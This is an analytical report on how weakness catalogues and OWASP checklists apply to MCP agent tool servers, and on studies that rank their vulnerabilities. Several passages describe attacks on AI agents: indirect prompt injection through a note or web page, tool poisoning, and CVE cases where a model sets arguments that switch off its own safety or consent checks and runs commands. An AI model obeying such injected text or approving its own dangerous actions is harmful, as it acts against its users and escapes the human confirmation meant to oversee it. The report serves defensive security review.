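# Security checklists for AI agent tool servers: what common vulnerability classifications cover and what they miss

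## What is an agent tool server, and what is it checked against?

An agent tool server is a program that offers functions and data to an AI agent. One server might read files; another might query a company's database or send email. The agent consists of a language model and the application around it. The model only produces text, which can affect things outside the conversation when the application turns part of it into a request and a tool server carries out that request.

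Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released in November 2024. Before that, developers mostly wrote a separate connector for each service they wanted a model to reach. When the project's maintainers announced the July 2026 version, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate download counts, so that figure is only a rough guide to how much the kits are used.

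Security reviewers of these servers mostly work from lists written for ordinary software. The best known are the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of programming mistakes that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, and the lists of OWASP, a foundation devoted to application security. These lists were designed for programs that people reach through a browser, or that other programs call in ways a programmer fixed beforehand, whereas a tool server is usually called by a language model.

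### One tool call from start to finish

MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that connects only to that server. The server offers the functions. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing permissions and obtaining the user's consent.

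Suppose a user keeps notes in a folder and has connected a small notes server to an assistant. The user asks what the notes contain about the March budget.

The host first needs to know what the server can do. Its client sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition of each tool. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, the definition of a simple note reader might look like this:

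```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Return the text of a note in the notes folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "filename": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["filename"]
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the tool's arguments and their types. Here it requires one text argument, the file name, but doesn't restrict what that text contains.

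The host then adds the definition to the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its next output. The model selects this tool for the user's question based on the tool's name and description, and writes the argument, such as `march-budget.txt`. The client sends the tool name and argument to the server in a `tools/call` request.

The server's code then opens the file, using the privileges of the server process. This is the first step that accesses the disk, and the model has no file access of its own. The server returns the text of the note, the host adds it to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool. If the call fails because of a bad argument, the server returns an error message meant to let the model correct the argument and try again. A refusal by the server therefore often leads to a second attempt with different input.

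The server receives very little context. By design, the host keeps the full conversation so that one server cannot read what the user discussed with another. This helps protect privacy, but it also means the notes server receives a file name with no indication of why anyone wants the file.

Older descriptions of MCP, such as the one in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a survey of MCP servers on the public internet, start with a handshake in which host and server agree on a version. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the sessions that tied later requests to the first (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries its own version and capability information. If a server needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, it issues an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

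Tools are one of three things that a server can offer. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sorts them by who sets them off:

| Kind | Who controls it | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The model | Writing a file, sending a request to an outside service |
| Resource | The application | File contents or a project's history, attached as background |
| Prompt | The user | A ready-made template behind a menu item or slash command |

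The notes server could offer the same note as a resource, which the application attaches when the user picks it, or through `read_note`, which the model can call whenever the conversation seems to warrant it. Both disclose the same content, but the model can call `read_note` without anyone having chosen that file. Padilla lists a fourth kind, sampling, in which a server sends the host's model a request to write something. The July revision deprecated sampling, though it still works.

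### Local servers and remote servers

An MCP server's security depends a great deal on where it runs, even though MCP messages mean the same thing over any transport.

A local server runs on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has. Users typically install such servers as packages from the public registries for JavaScript and Python code. The process inherits the user's rights, so unless someone confines it, a notes server can open every file that the user can, even if it is described as using only a notes folder. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and network, and warn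 users that the server has the same privileges as the client.

Roots, an older MCP feature, let a client tell a server which folders to use. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) explains that the protocol never confined the server to those folders, and the July revision deprecated the feature. Reviewers who find roots in an older server should not count them as access control.

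A remote server runs as an independent process at a web address and can serve many clients at once. It acts with the rights of the account that runs it and can use any database passwords or service keys its operator has given it. It may therefore have far more access than any one person who calls it. Cloud platforms often give such a server a public address by default. According to Padilla, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026.

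Anyone who finds such an address can send it requests without using an AI application. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the web-testing software maker PortSwigger, describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them. Yet Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the specification for remote connections, uses "should" rather than "must" for authentication, which means it is strongly recommended but not required for conformity.

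Park's explanation for this looseness is that when the host starts a local server for the person at the keyboard, that person is already the boundary of trust, so a separate login would add little. The same looseness is much riskier once a server has a public address. Some local servers are also exposed because they listen for web requests on the user's machine. A hostile website can sometimes reach them by pointing its own domain name at that machine, a trick known as DNS rebinding. The specification requires servers to check which site a request comes from, and recommends that a locally run server listen only on the machine's internal address.

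### One flaw in four vocabularies

The code for `read_note` might append the file name to the path of the notes folder and open the result. In a file path, two dots stand for the folder above, so a name containing enough of them would lead out of the notes folder and into the rest of the disk, perhaps to a file of passwords. The input schema would not block such a name, because the name is still text.

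The fix is well understood. The server works out the file's final location, following any links, and refuses the call unless that location is inside the notes folder. It is also sensible to run the server under an account that can read only the notes, so that a mistake in the check does less damage.

Security specialists use separate terms for a general type of mistake, a specific instance of it, the method of attacking it and its severity.

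*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) defines a weakness as a mistake or condition that, under the right circumstances, could leave a system open to attack. CWE is a numbered catalogue of weaknesses. CWE-22, for example, is the failure to keep a file path inside its intended folder. The entry applies to any product with that mistake, whether a notes server, a photo gallery or a printer.

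An exploitable bug in a particular version of a notes server is a vulnerability. If someone reports it and the report meets the rules, it receives an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of individual vulnerabilities, under an identifier made up of a year and a serial number. Thousands of CVE entries can trace back to a single CWE entry, and one vulnerability can involve several weaknesses. For example, if the notes server also lets strangers call it, missing authorisation is another weakness. A lack of CVE entries is weak evidence that a server is safe. If one developer published the server last month, it may only mean that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities in it.

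An attack pattern describes how an attacker exploits a weakness. For example, the path traversal entry in the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), another MITRE catalogue, covers how an attacker probes for the flaw and uses it. Kumar and colleagues used 399 software weaknesses from CWE and 615 attack patterns from CAPEC to link the weaknesses they found in server code to the attacks those weaknesses permit.

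Severity has its own scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the attack needs a login or some action by a user, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, which is still widely used alongside the newer version 4.0, a flaw that lets anyone on the network read sensitive files without a login, but not change anything, has a base score of 7.5, or "high". If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, the score drops to 6.5, or "medium". The base score doesn't account for what a particular owner keeps in those files, so a flaw that exposes recipes can score the same as one that exposes medical records.

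### What a checklist is for

A catalogue of several hundred weaknesses is too long to use in a review. A checklist selects some of them and turns each one into something a reviewer can test. For example, CWE-22 becomes the question "Does every tool that accepts a file name confirm that the final path lies inside the permitted folder?" A reviewer can answer that by reading the code, or by requesting a file outside the folder and checking the server's response.

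Developers use checklists before release, while changes are still easy to make. Checklists help reviewers mainly with coverage, since two people with the same list will at least have examined the same things and can show what they examined. A company that wants to connect its staff's assistants to a vendor's server may never see the code, but it can use a recognised list to demand evidence on specific points.

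The MCP specification contains a very short checklist. Servers must validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. These duties are reasonable, but a reviewer could not do much with the list because it doesn't specify which access controls are proper or what "sanitise" means. That word has a settled meaning for text sent to a web page (neutralise anything the browser would run as code), but none for text sent to a language model. Longer checklists exist largely to define such terms. Some are generic, written for all kinds of web and API software, and others are agent-specific, written for AI agents or their tool servers.

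All of these lists assume the reader knows a few terms, including authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which decides what that caller may do. A server can authenticate callers correctly and still fail at authorisation. PortSwigger gives the example of a server that hides a tool from some users but still runs it if they call it by name.

Injection occurs when a program treats input meant as data as a command, query, path or code. In the `read_note` flaw, for example, the program treats a string meant as a name as a file path. In prompt injection, a language model treats text as an instruction even though the source of the text had no authority to instruct it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or a tool's result.

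A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to put its debugging output in a file there that happened to hold the billing records. The user could not have changed that file directly, but the compiler could, and it overwrote the records.

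The blog post *Why MCP security is different* describes the same problem in tool servers, where a server with elevated privileges acts on requests without knowing which user made them. This description fits a server that asks for no credentials, but not MCP servers in general, since a remote server that checks access tokens can tell its users apart. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses the term more narrowly, for servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity, where an attacker can exploit consent that the user gave earlier.

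### How a tool server differs from an ordinary web service

PortSwigger's premise that a tool server has the same flaws as any other API holds for everything in the `read_note` example. Padilla argues that MCP also brings attacks with no direct counterpart in web security. One of Padilla's examples is path traversal through the cursor, the marker a client uses to request the next page of a long list. This example is weak because the cursor is just a new place to put a bad path, and CWE-22 already covers that mistake. Padilla is more persuasive in arguing that tool descriptions and resource contents enter the model's context as trusted material before the model writes the arguments for a tool call.

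In an ordinary web shop, a programmer writes the checkout page to call the stock service, then the payment service, then the shipping service. A reviewer can read that order in the code and ask what could go wrong at each step. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fixed plan. The model chooses each call and generates its arguments at run time, so the same request from the same user can produce different sequences on different days. A small flaw in one server can therefore become part of a combination of calls that its programmer never considered.

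The choice also depends on what the model has just read. Suppose the user's assistant is connected to a mail server as well as the notes server, and the March budget note includes a paragraph the user once pasted in from a website. If that paragraph contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the note to some address, the model may treat it as part of the task and call the mail tool. Without that paragraph, it would have answered the question and stopped. The specification recommends that hosts let a person refuse tool calls, and a host that does so gives the user a chance to stop this one. The notes server has no part in that decision. Its code works as described, and a reviewer who read every line would not find the call to the mail tool.

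## How do weakness categories and generic checklists apply to a tool server?

Reviewers apply weakness categories to a tool server much as they do to any other program. They find a mistake in the code, look up the catalogue entry that describes it, and use the entry to test for the mistake and fix it. This works well for the path flaw in `read_note`. The March budget note is harder to classify because the notes server's code had no mistake.

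### CWE's levels and the rule for choosing a label

CWE sorts weaknesses by how abstract they are. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a guide to weaknesses in AI products, has the full definitions of the levels, which come down to this:

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A theme shared by many weaknesses | CWE-707, improper neutralisation |
| Class | Abstract, usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-77, command injection |
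| Base | Specific enough to come with methods of detection and prevention | CWE-78, operating system (OS) command injection |
| Variant | Tied to a type of product, often to one language or technology | CWE-95, injection into a function that evaluates text as code |

"Neutralisation" means removing, rejecting or disarming the parts of an input that the next program would treat as instructions. For example, many command shells treat a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. If a tool puts a file name into a shell command, it has to stop the shell from treating a semicolon in the name that way. CWE-78 covers failure to do this, and its parent, CWE-77, covers the same failure in any command language.

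The lower levels are more useful for repairs. A developer who hears that a server has "OS command injection" knows to check the lines where the server starts other programs, whereas "improper neutralisation" is too general to show where to look. The usual repair is to start the program directly and pass the file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it.

MITRE wants analysts to find a vulnerability's root cause and label it with the most specific entry that fits, usually a base-level one. *CWE-1427*, MITRE's entry on prompt injection, describes the base level as preferred for this purpose. Since version 4.12, published in 2023, MITRE has also noted on every entry whether to use it as a label. Some entries are "allowed" and others "discouraged". Views, which only collect other entries, are "prohibited".

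A root cause is easy to confuse with an impact. "Strangers can read the password file" is an impact, and a dozen different mistakes could produce it. One such mistake is that the server never checks where a file path leads, which is a root cause someone can repair.

Analysts often break the rule that labels should be specific. MITRE discourages labelling vulnerabilities as CWE-20 (improper input validation), yet CIRCL's *CWE-20*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 17,285 with that label. Vulnerabilities in tool servers are also labelled too broadly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7593* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in an MCP server with a function named `execute_command`. The record describes the flaw as OS command injection but labels it with the broader CWE-77. In a podcast that MITRE's *News & Events*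 (2026) summarises, CWE staff named overly broad labels as one of the most common problems.

Some vulnerabilities involve more than one weakness, either in a chain, where one leads to the next, or in a composite, where all must be present at once. CVE Find's *CWE-78 Detalhe* includes a chain from an AI agent platform. The platform kept a list of forbidden commands but didn't account for the different ways to write the same file path. An attacker could add a redundant element to a path so that it no longer matched the list but still pointed to the same file, and the forbidden command ran. The chain runs from the unhandled path spelling (CWE-55) to the incomplete list (CWE-184) to the command injection (CWE-78). Fixing any of the three stops this attack, but a fix that handles only that one spelling may not last, because the next attacker may find another.

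### What the generic checklists ask for

The obvious generic lists for reviewing a tool server are the OWASP Top 10, the OWASP API Security Top 10, OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) and MITRE's CWE Top 25. They are different kinds of document, which becomes clear when a reviewer looks up the same flaw in each. Suppose the notes server also has a `delete_note` tool that it hides from ordinary users but runs for anyone who calls it by name.

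| List | Form | Where the flaw appears |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2025) | Ten broad risks | Broken access control, in first place |
| OWASP API Security Top 10 (2023) | Ten risks for programs that other programs call | Broken function level authorisation |
| OWASP ASVS 5.0 (2025) | About 350 requirements to verify | A requirement that only callers with explicit permission can reach a function |
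| CWE Top 25 (2025) | A ranking of weaknesses | CWE-862, missing authorisation, in fourth place |

The OWASP Top 10 is mainly meant to raise awareness. Besides access control, it covers misconfiguration, the software supply chain, cryptography, injection, insecure design, authentication, software and data integrity, logging and alerting, and the mishandling of exceptional conditions. MITRE lists all ten in CWE as groups of weaknesses, so a reviewer can go from a broad risk to specific entries. Server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, had its own category in 2021. OWASP has since moved it under access control, which makes it easier to overlook when reviewing a server that mainly fetches web pages.

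A tool server is an API, so the API list seems a natural choice. It divides authorisation much more finely than the general Top 10, separating permission to use a function (may this caller delete notes at all?), to reach a particular object (may this caller delete this note?), and to see or change particular fields. It also covers excessive resource consumption, forgotten old versions of an API, and too much trust in data from other services. However, the 2023 edition dropped injection as a separate category, so a team that used only this list could examine the notes server's permissions thoroughly and never test `read_note` for path traversal.

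ASVS comes closest to a checklist. Each requirement begins with "Verify that" and describes a condition that an application either passes or fails. One file-handling requirement, for example, is that the application build paths from names it generated itself or strictly validate any name a user supplied. The standard has three levels of rigour, so a hobby project need not meet the same requirements as a bank. The chapters on file handling, authorisation, access tokens and configuration apply almost unchanged to a tool server, but those on browser pages matter little.

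The CWE Top 25 is a ranking of weaknesses and contains no requirements. MITRE computes it from how often each weakness appears in CVE records and how severe those vulnerabilities are on average. The ranking helps reviewers decide what to check first when time is short, but it covers all software, and several of its places go to memory errors, which are rare in the JavaScript and Python that most tool servers use. It also carries over labelling mistakes from the records. If analysts file a command injection in an MCP server under CWE-77 when it belongs under CWE-78, the ranking counts it toward the wrong weakness.

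None of the four has a dedicated entry for prompt injection, which OWASP covers in a separate list for applications built on language models.

### How CWE treats AI

MITRE added its view of AI-related weaknesses, View 1448, to CWE in version 4.20, released in April 2026. The view contains 17 weaknesses, and only four of them are specific to AI:

| Entry | Weakness |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Failing to handle inputs altered so that a recognition system misidentifies them |
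| CWE-1426 | Failing to check the output of a generative model |
| CWE-1427 | Building prompts in a way that lets outside text pass as instructions |
| CWE-1434 | Running a generative model with settings that cause too many errors |

The other 13 are ordinary weaknesses that turn up often in AI products, including path traversal (CWE-22), OS command injection (CWE-78), missing authorisation (CWE-862) and SSRF (CWE-918). One is CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, for which MITRE now lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name. AI security practitioners use that phrase for an agent that can do more than its task requires. CWE-250 describes a much older problem, and the older advice to grant only the privileges a task needs also applies to agents.

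As first published, CWE's View 1448 had no entry for exposed secrets, such as a password written into a server's code. CWE has several entries for that mistake outside the view, so a reviewer who treats the view as a complete checklist for AI products will miss them.

In a note on research gaps, MITRE admits that analysts still struggle to distinguish common attacks on AI products from the weaknesses that allow them. The term "prompt injection", for example, describes what an attacker does, whereas CWE needs to describe what the developer got wrong. One developer may have mixed web text into the system's instructions, and another may have given the model a tool with far too much power. The same attack works against both products, but they need different fixes.

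In the note, MITRE also treats the model's inability to separate instructions from data as a less fundamental difference than many AI researchers do, because CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the training data. This is reasonable for a catalogue, which can describe a behaviour without explaining it, but it helps less with repairs. A developer can add a missing path check in an afternoon, and the check will then work every time, but nobody can patch a tendency learned in training that way.

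MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the entry on unchecked model output, goes further and compares many prompt injection vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection. In that older attack, a program safely stores hostile text in its database. Another part of the program later trusts the text because it came from that database, and builds a query with it. In MITRE's comparison, model output can play the same role as the stored text. The comparison works well when a tool server puts a model-written argument into a query, and the remedy is the same. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises parameterised queries, which keep values separate from the command, for any database operation that involves model output. The comparison works less well for the March budget note, where the call to the mail tool was well formed and contained nothing to neutralise.

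MITRE discourages using CWE-1426 as a label, partly because people misread it. The entry's mapping notes recommend CWE-77 instead for most cases of prompt injection. But MITRE published that advice in July 2024 and added CWE-1427, a more specific child of CWE-77, that November. An analyst who follows the advice will therefore break the general rule of choosing the most specific entry. GCVE's *CWE 1426*, a copy of the entry from July 2026, still has the old recommendation, and MITRE did not revise the entry's mapping notes in the next release.

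CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. Most of the changes are to the catalogue's structure. "Categories" became "groupings" because people kept confusing them with classes, and entries can now use AI-specific lifecycle phases to describe how a weakness arises. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* still includes a view for AI but has none for agents or tool servers. MITRE's comparison with version 4.20 shows no change in the membership of the grouping for AI-specific weaknesses. An entry on agents would belong in that grouping, so version 5.0 does not appear to have added one.

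### What CWE-1427 covers

CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", is the closest CWE entry to prompt injection. It applies when a product builds prompts for a large language model (LLM) from outside data in a way that the model cannot distinguish user input from the developer's directives. As a child of CWE-77, it treats the prompt as a kind of command and outside text as something that can change the command's meaning.

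MITRE illustrates the entry with a small program that inserts two CWE identifiers typed by the user into a prompt and asks the model to explain the difference between them. If the user adds a further request after the second identifier, the model may carry that out too. Accepting only "CWE-" followed by a number fixes this program completely, because a valid identifier cannot contain an instruction. The same approach would fail for an assistant that summarises web pages, because its valid input is ordinary prose, and it is much harder to determine whether ordinary prose can be neutralised.

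Another of MITRE's examples shows how the advice becomes weaker when the input is free text. A joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, and reveals the token when a user asks about it. MITRE first suggests adding instructions never to repeat the secret, and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated" afterwards. That seems generous, given that MITRE also warns that a model's behaviour varies between runs, and recommends repeating each test several times and testing again with every new model. MITRE's last suggestion is better, which is to redesign the program so that the secret never enters the prompt.

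The entry is ambiguous about indirect prompt injection. Its extended description treats external sources such as Wikipedia as potentially malicious, which suggests that the entry covers these attacks. The mapping comment is more restrictive, and says an analyst should confirm that the problem is improper neutralisation while the product builds a prompt. If the product used third-party sources that it should never have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", a different CWE might be needed, though MITRE doesn't name one.

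Analysts have applied CWE-1427 to tool servers, although the host builds the prompt and runs the model. A stricter reading would apply CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 to the host and classify the server's mistakes under the ordinary entries. GCVE's *CWE-1427* listed 19 vulnerabilities with this label in mid-October 2026, including one in Context7, a documentation service that coding agents reach through an MCP server. Attackers could place instructions in a feature for custom AI guidance, and the server passed them on to every agent that asked for the documentation.

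Nineteen is a small number for a problem that gets so much attention, and even small counts can contain errors. vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, a later list from a site that aggregates vulnerability records, includes a flaw in building-control software that has nothing to do with language models. The flaw makes the program load an attacker's file in place of its own. Someone probably typed an extra digit, because CWE-427 covers programs that search for files in unsafe places.

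### Labelling one vulnerability

Deciding whether a flaw gets a CVE number is separate from choosing the CWE label for its record. *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities* is the CVE Program's guidance for AI products, published on 18 February 2025, and MITRE's AI view still referred readers to it in April 2026. In the records for GitLab, Context7 and an Amazon package of agent tools, the organisations that assign CVE numbers list the affected product as an application or a package with a range of versions, rather than a language model.

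The same is true of CVE-2026-77931, which the security company VulnCheck published on 15 October 2026. It concerns MoviePilot, an open-source program for managing a collection of films and television series. MoviePilot has a built-in agent with tools for searching the web, reading pages and running commands on the machine. GCVE's copy of the record describes an attack with these steps:

1. An attacker puts instructions in a web page, or in the descriptive data of a file-sharing download.
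2. An administrator's agent reads that content, and the model takes the text as an instruction.
3. The model calls the command tool. One of the tool's arguments, `confirm_dangerous`, states that a dangerous command has been confirmed, and the model sets it to true.
4. With that argument set, the tool skips its list of forbidden commands.
5. The tool accepts the call because the session belongs to an administrator, and a shell runs the command.

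VulnCheck titled the record "Command Injection" and gave it one label, CWE-1427. Other labels also fit, and each leads a developer to a different repair:

| Label | What it identifies in MoviePilot | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | The model obeys text from a web page | Keep outside text apart from instructions and test the model repeatedly |
| CWE-78, OS command injection | A shell runs text that an attacker influenced | Replace the general command tool with a few fixed operations |
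| CWE-94, code injection | Model output goes straight to a component that executes it | Stop executing model output, or do it only in a sandbox |
| CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision | The model can switch off the safety check itself | Take the confirmation from the user, through a channel that the model cannot write to |
| CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | Reading a web page happens with an administrator's rights | Withhold the command tool from sessions that read outside content |

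CWE-78 describes MoviePilot's tool less accurately than the record's title suggests. MITRE defines the weakness as a failure to neutralise special elements that could change the *intended* command, such as a semicolon in a file name. MoviePilot's tool is meant to run whatever it receives, so it has no intended command and escaping semicolons would achieve nothing. The repair in the table goes further than the standard one by changing the tool's purpose.

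CWE-184 is a poor fit, even though the attack gets past a list of forbidden commands. According to CIRCL's *CWE-184*, the entry applies when such a list is incomplete. MoviePilot's list may well be incomplete, but the record describes a way to skip it altogether, so the attack would work even against a complete list. Missing authorisation is also a poor fit, because the tool does check for an administrator and finds one. The tool is a confused deputy, using an administrator's authority for whoever wrote the web page.

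CWE-1427 correctly describes how the attacker gets in, but a developer who has only that label will be led to the least dependable fix in the table, better separation of outside text. That fix would make the model less likely to obey a hostile page, but a single successful attack would still run a command on the machine. Moving the confirmation out of the model's reach would protect the user even when the model is fooled, provided the user reads what they are approving. CWE-807 is therefore arguably closer to the root cause, though analysts who blame the model's gullibility would disagree.

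The record could have carried both labels, along with CWE-250. CVE records can hold several, and OSV's *CVE-2026-16224* (2026), an earlier MoviePilot record about improper authorisation, has two. Because this record lists only CWE-1427, a company that searches its vulnerability database for OS command injection by CWE number will not find this flaw.

Amazon disclosed two similar flaws in its agent tools in August 2026. The tools ask a person for consent before they run commands or code. According to vuln.today, Amazon disclosed on 3 August that a crafted prompt could make the model turn off the consent request in the shell tool by setting an argument called `non_interactive`. Three weeks later, it disclosed that the model could bypass consent in the Python tool by passing the equivalent argument through a second tool that runs calls in batches. Both records are labelled CWE-1427. A label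 such as CWE-807 on the first might have prompted someone to search the package for every other argument that lets the model approve its own requests.

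## Which weaknesses recur, and why do the studies rank them differently?

Studies of tool servers keep finding the same few weaknesses, but rank them differently: missing authentication and authorisation, injection, and file paths that lead outside their intended folder. Missing authorisation is the most common weakness in one large scan of source code, yet unauthorised access accounts for only two of the 24 vulnerabilities in a collection of CVE records. The rankings differ mostly because the researchers examined different sources and used different criteria for what to count.

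### Source code, CVE records and live servers

Kumar and colleagues worked from source code. They took 222 MCP server projects from GitHub, all written in Python and all with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), and downloaded them on 5 January 2026. Two analysis programs, CodeQL and Joern, searched the code for patterns that match CWE entries. A third scanner, from Cisco, read up to five files each in some of the projects. At least one pattern matched in 191 of the 222 projects, or 86%. The programs produced 15,962 findings under 51 CWE entries, and five entries made up three-quarters of them:

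| Weakness | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | 30.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosed (CWE-200) | 15.9% |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 15.3% |
| Faulty authentication (CWE-287) | 7.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 6.7% |

A finding here is code that matches a query, and it may not be a real vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, drafted the 54 Joern queries from the names and descriptions of the weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues then ran each query and had it revised until it worked without errors, but a query that runs without errors can still match harmless code. The paper gives no figure for precision, the share of findings that are real, so the share of projects with an exploitable flaw could be well below 86%. Servers written in other languages may also have a different mix of weaknesses.

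CVE records are much closer to confirmed vulnerabilities, but there are far fewer of them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE register for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and empty entries left 108. Of those, 72 concerned something else with the same initials, such as chip packaging or a Linux driver. Another 12 mentioned the protocol only in passing or were incomplete, which left 24.

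Of the 24 records, seven were command injection, five were path traversal and four were remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. These three types made up two-thirds of the total. Two records were unauthorised access and two were DNS rebinding. There was one case each of hard-coded credentials, cross-site scripting and a pattern-matching flaw that can hang a program, and one record fitted no type.

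With so few records, one more case of unauthorised access would raise its share from 8% to 12%. Only 11 of the 24 vulnerabilities are in servers, while eight are in clients and five in developer kits. The results also depend heavily on how the records are filtered. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a nearly identical search, also up to February 2026, which returned 116 records. Two of its authors kept 35 as directly related to open-source MCP servers, about three times the 11 server vulnerabilities that He and colleagues kept. Adding security advisories and issue reports from 100 GitHub projects brought their collection to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, so a keyword search of the register misses a good part of what maintainers know about.

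Padilla tested servers that were running on the public internet. In four rounds in July 2026, Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, sent each one an MCP handshake and confirmed 640 servers. A program called Corvus then tested 414 of them, partly by reading their tool definitions and partly by sending hostile arguments and examining the replies. It flagged this many servers in each category:

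| Category | Servers flagged, of 414 | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication deficiencies | 380 | High |
| Accepting malformed protocol messages | 52 | Medium |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | Critical |
| Command injection | 38 | Critical |
| Bypassing the declared input schema | 31 | Medium |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | Critical |
| Manipulated resource addresses | 24 | High |
| Prompt injection | 22 | High |
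| Exposed tokens | 18 | High |
| Supply chain indicators | 14 | Medium |

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in a tool's name, description or schema. A server can appear in several rows, and the rows add up to 655 flags. The 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla reported to maintainers are a much smaller set, which Padilla reviewed by hand. Padilla didn't measure the precision of the individual tests and advises readers to treat the category counts as estimates.

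Padilla worked alone, so nobody else checked the 68, and some of the evidence is indirect. In one SSRF case, a request for a cloud provider's internal metadata address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the baseline call. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the address and, by implication, the cloud credentials available there. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a metadata service normally answers almost at once, so the connection could just as well have timed out.

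### Why missing authorisation leads one ranking and nearly disappears from another

A source code scanner can report missing checks. For example, it can file `delete_note` under CWE-862 if a request can reach the tool's code without passing anything the scanner recognises as a permission check. It can do this without any information about who will use the server or whether a gateway in front of it checks permissions. Kumar and colleagues also treat every client as untrusted. Under that assumption, an unchecked tool is a weakness even on a server that runs only on its owner's laptop, where the person at the keyboard could delete the note anyway.

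Missing checks also pile up. CWE-862 accounts for roughly 4,850 findings in 154 projects, or about 31 per project. A developer who decides once to leave permissions out can produce a finding for every function affected. Counting projects instead of findings makes the ranking much flatter:

| Weakness | Projects with at least one finding, of 222 |
|---|---|
| Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | 154 |
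| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 129 |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 123 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 82 |

Path traversal isn't among the top five weaknesses by number of findings, but more than a third of the projects have it. The count by project is more useful than the number of findings to someone reviewing one unfamiliar server.

A weakness gets a CVE record only if someone finds it, regards it as a flaw, reports it and persuades an assigning organisation to accept it. Injection suits this process well because a reporter can show that a crafted argument runs a command, which is hard to dispute. A missing permission check is easier to defend as a design decision, particularly when the developer says the server is meant for local use. Reporters probably also put more effort into severe flaws, which may partly explain why 21 of the 24 vulnerabilities that He and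 colleagues collected are rated high or critical.

Some researchers deliberately exclude missing authorisation. For *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search more than 19,000 open-source server projects. They told the agents to ignore missing authentication and authorisation because most MCP servers are known to lack both, though the verifying agent disregarded this instruction in 17% of instances. Excluding them makes sense when looking for surprising bugs, but it means the results can omit a weakness because it is so common.

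Their confirmed vulnerabilities resemble those in the CVE collection. SQL injection was the most common at 26%, followed by remote code execution at 22.5% and path traversal at 19%. Authentication bypass made up 7.5%, but this category covers only servers whose login doesn't work properly, so a server with no login could not be counted.

Oliveira and Fiser also show that only a small share of raw findings can turn out to be confirmed. Their first agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. They drew a random sample of 2,287 of these, and another agent narrowed it to 438. They checked those by hand and confirmed 93, or about 4% of the sample. They then multiplied 4.1% by the 19,000 projects to estimate that the projects contain some 770 exploitable vulnerabilities. But the 4.1% is a share of reported vulnerabilities, not of projects. Applied to the 15,000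 reports, it gives a little over 600, or more if the agent that narrowed the sample discarded real vulnerabilities.

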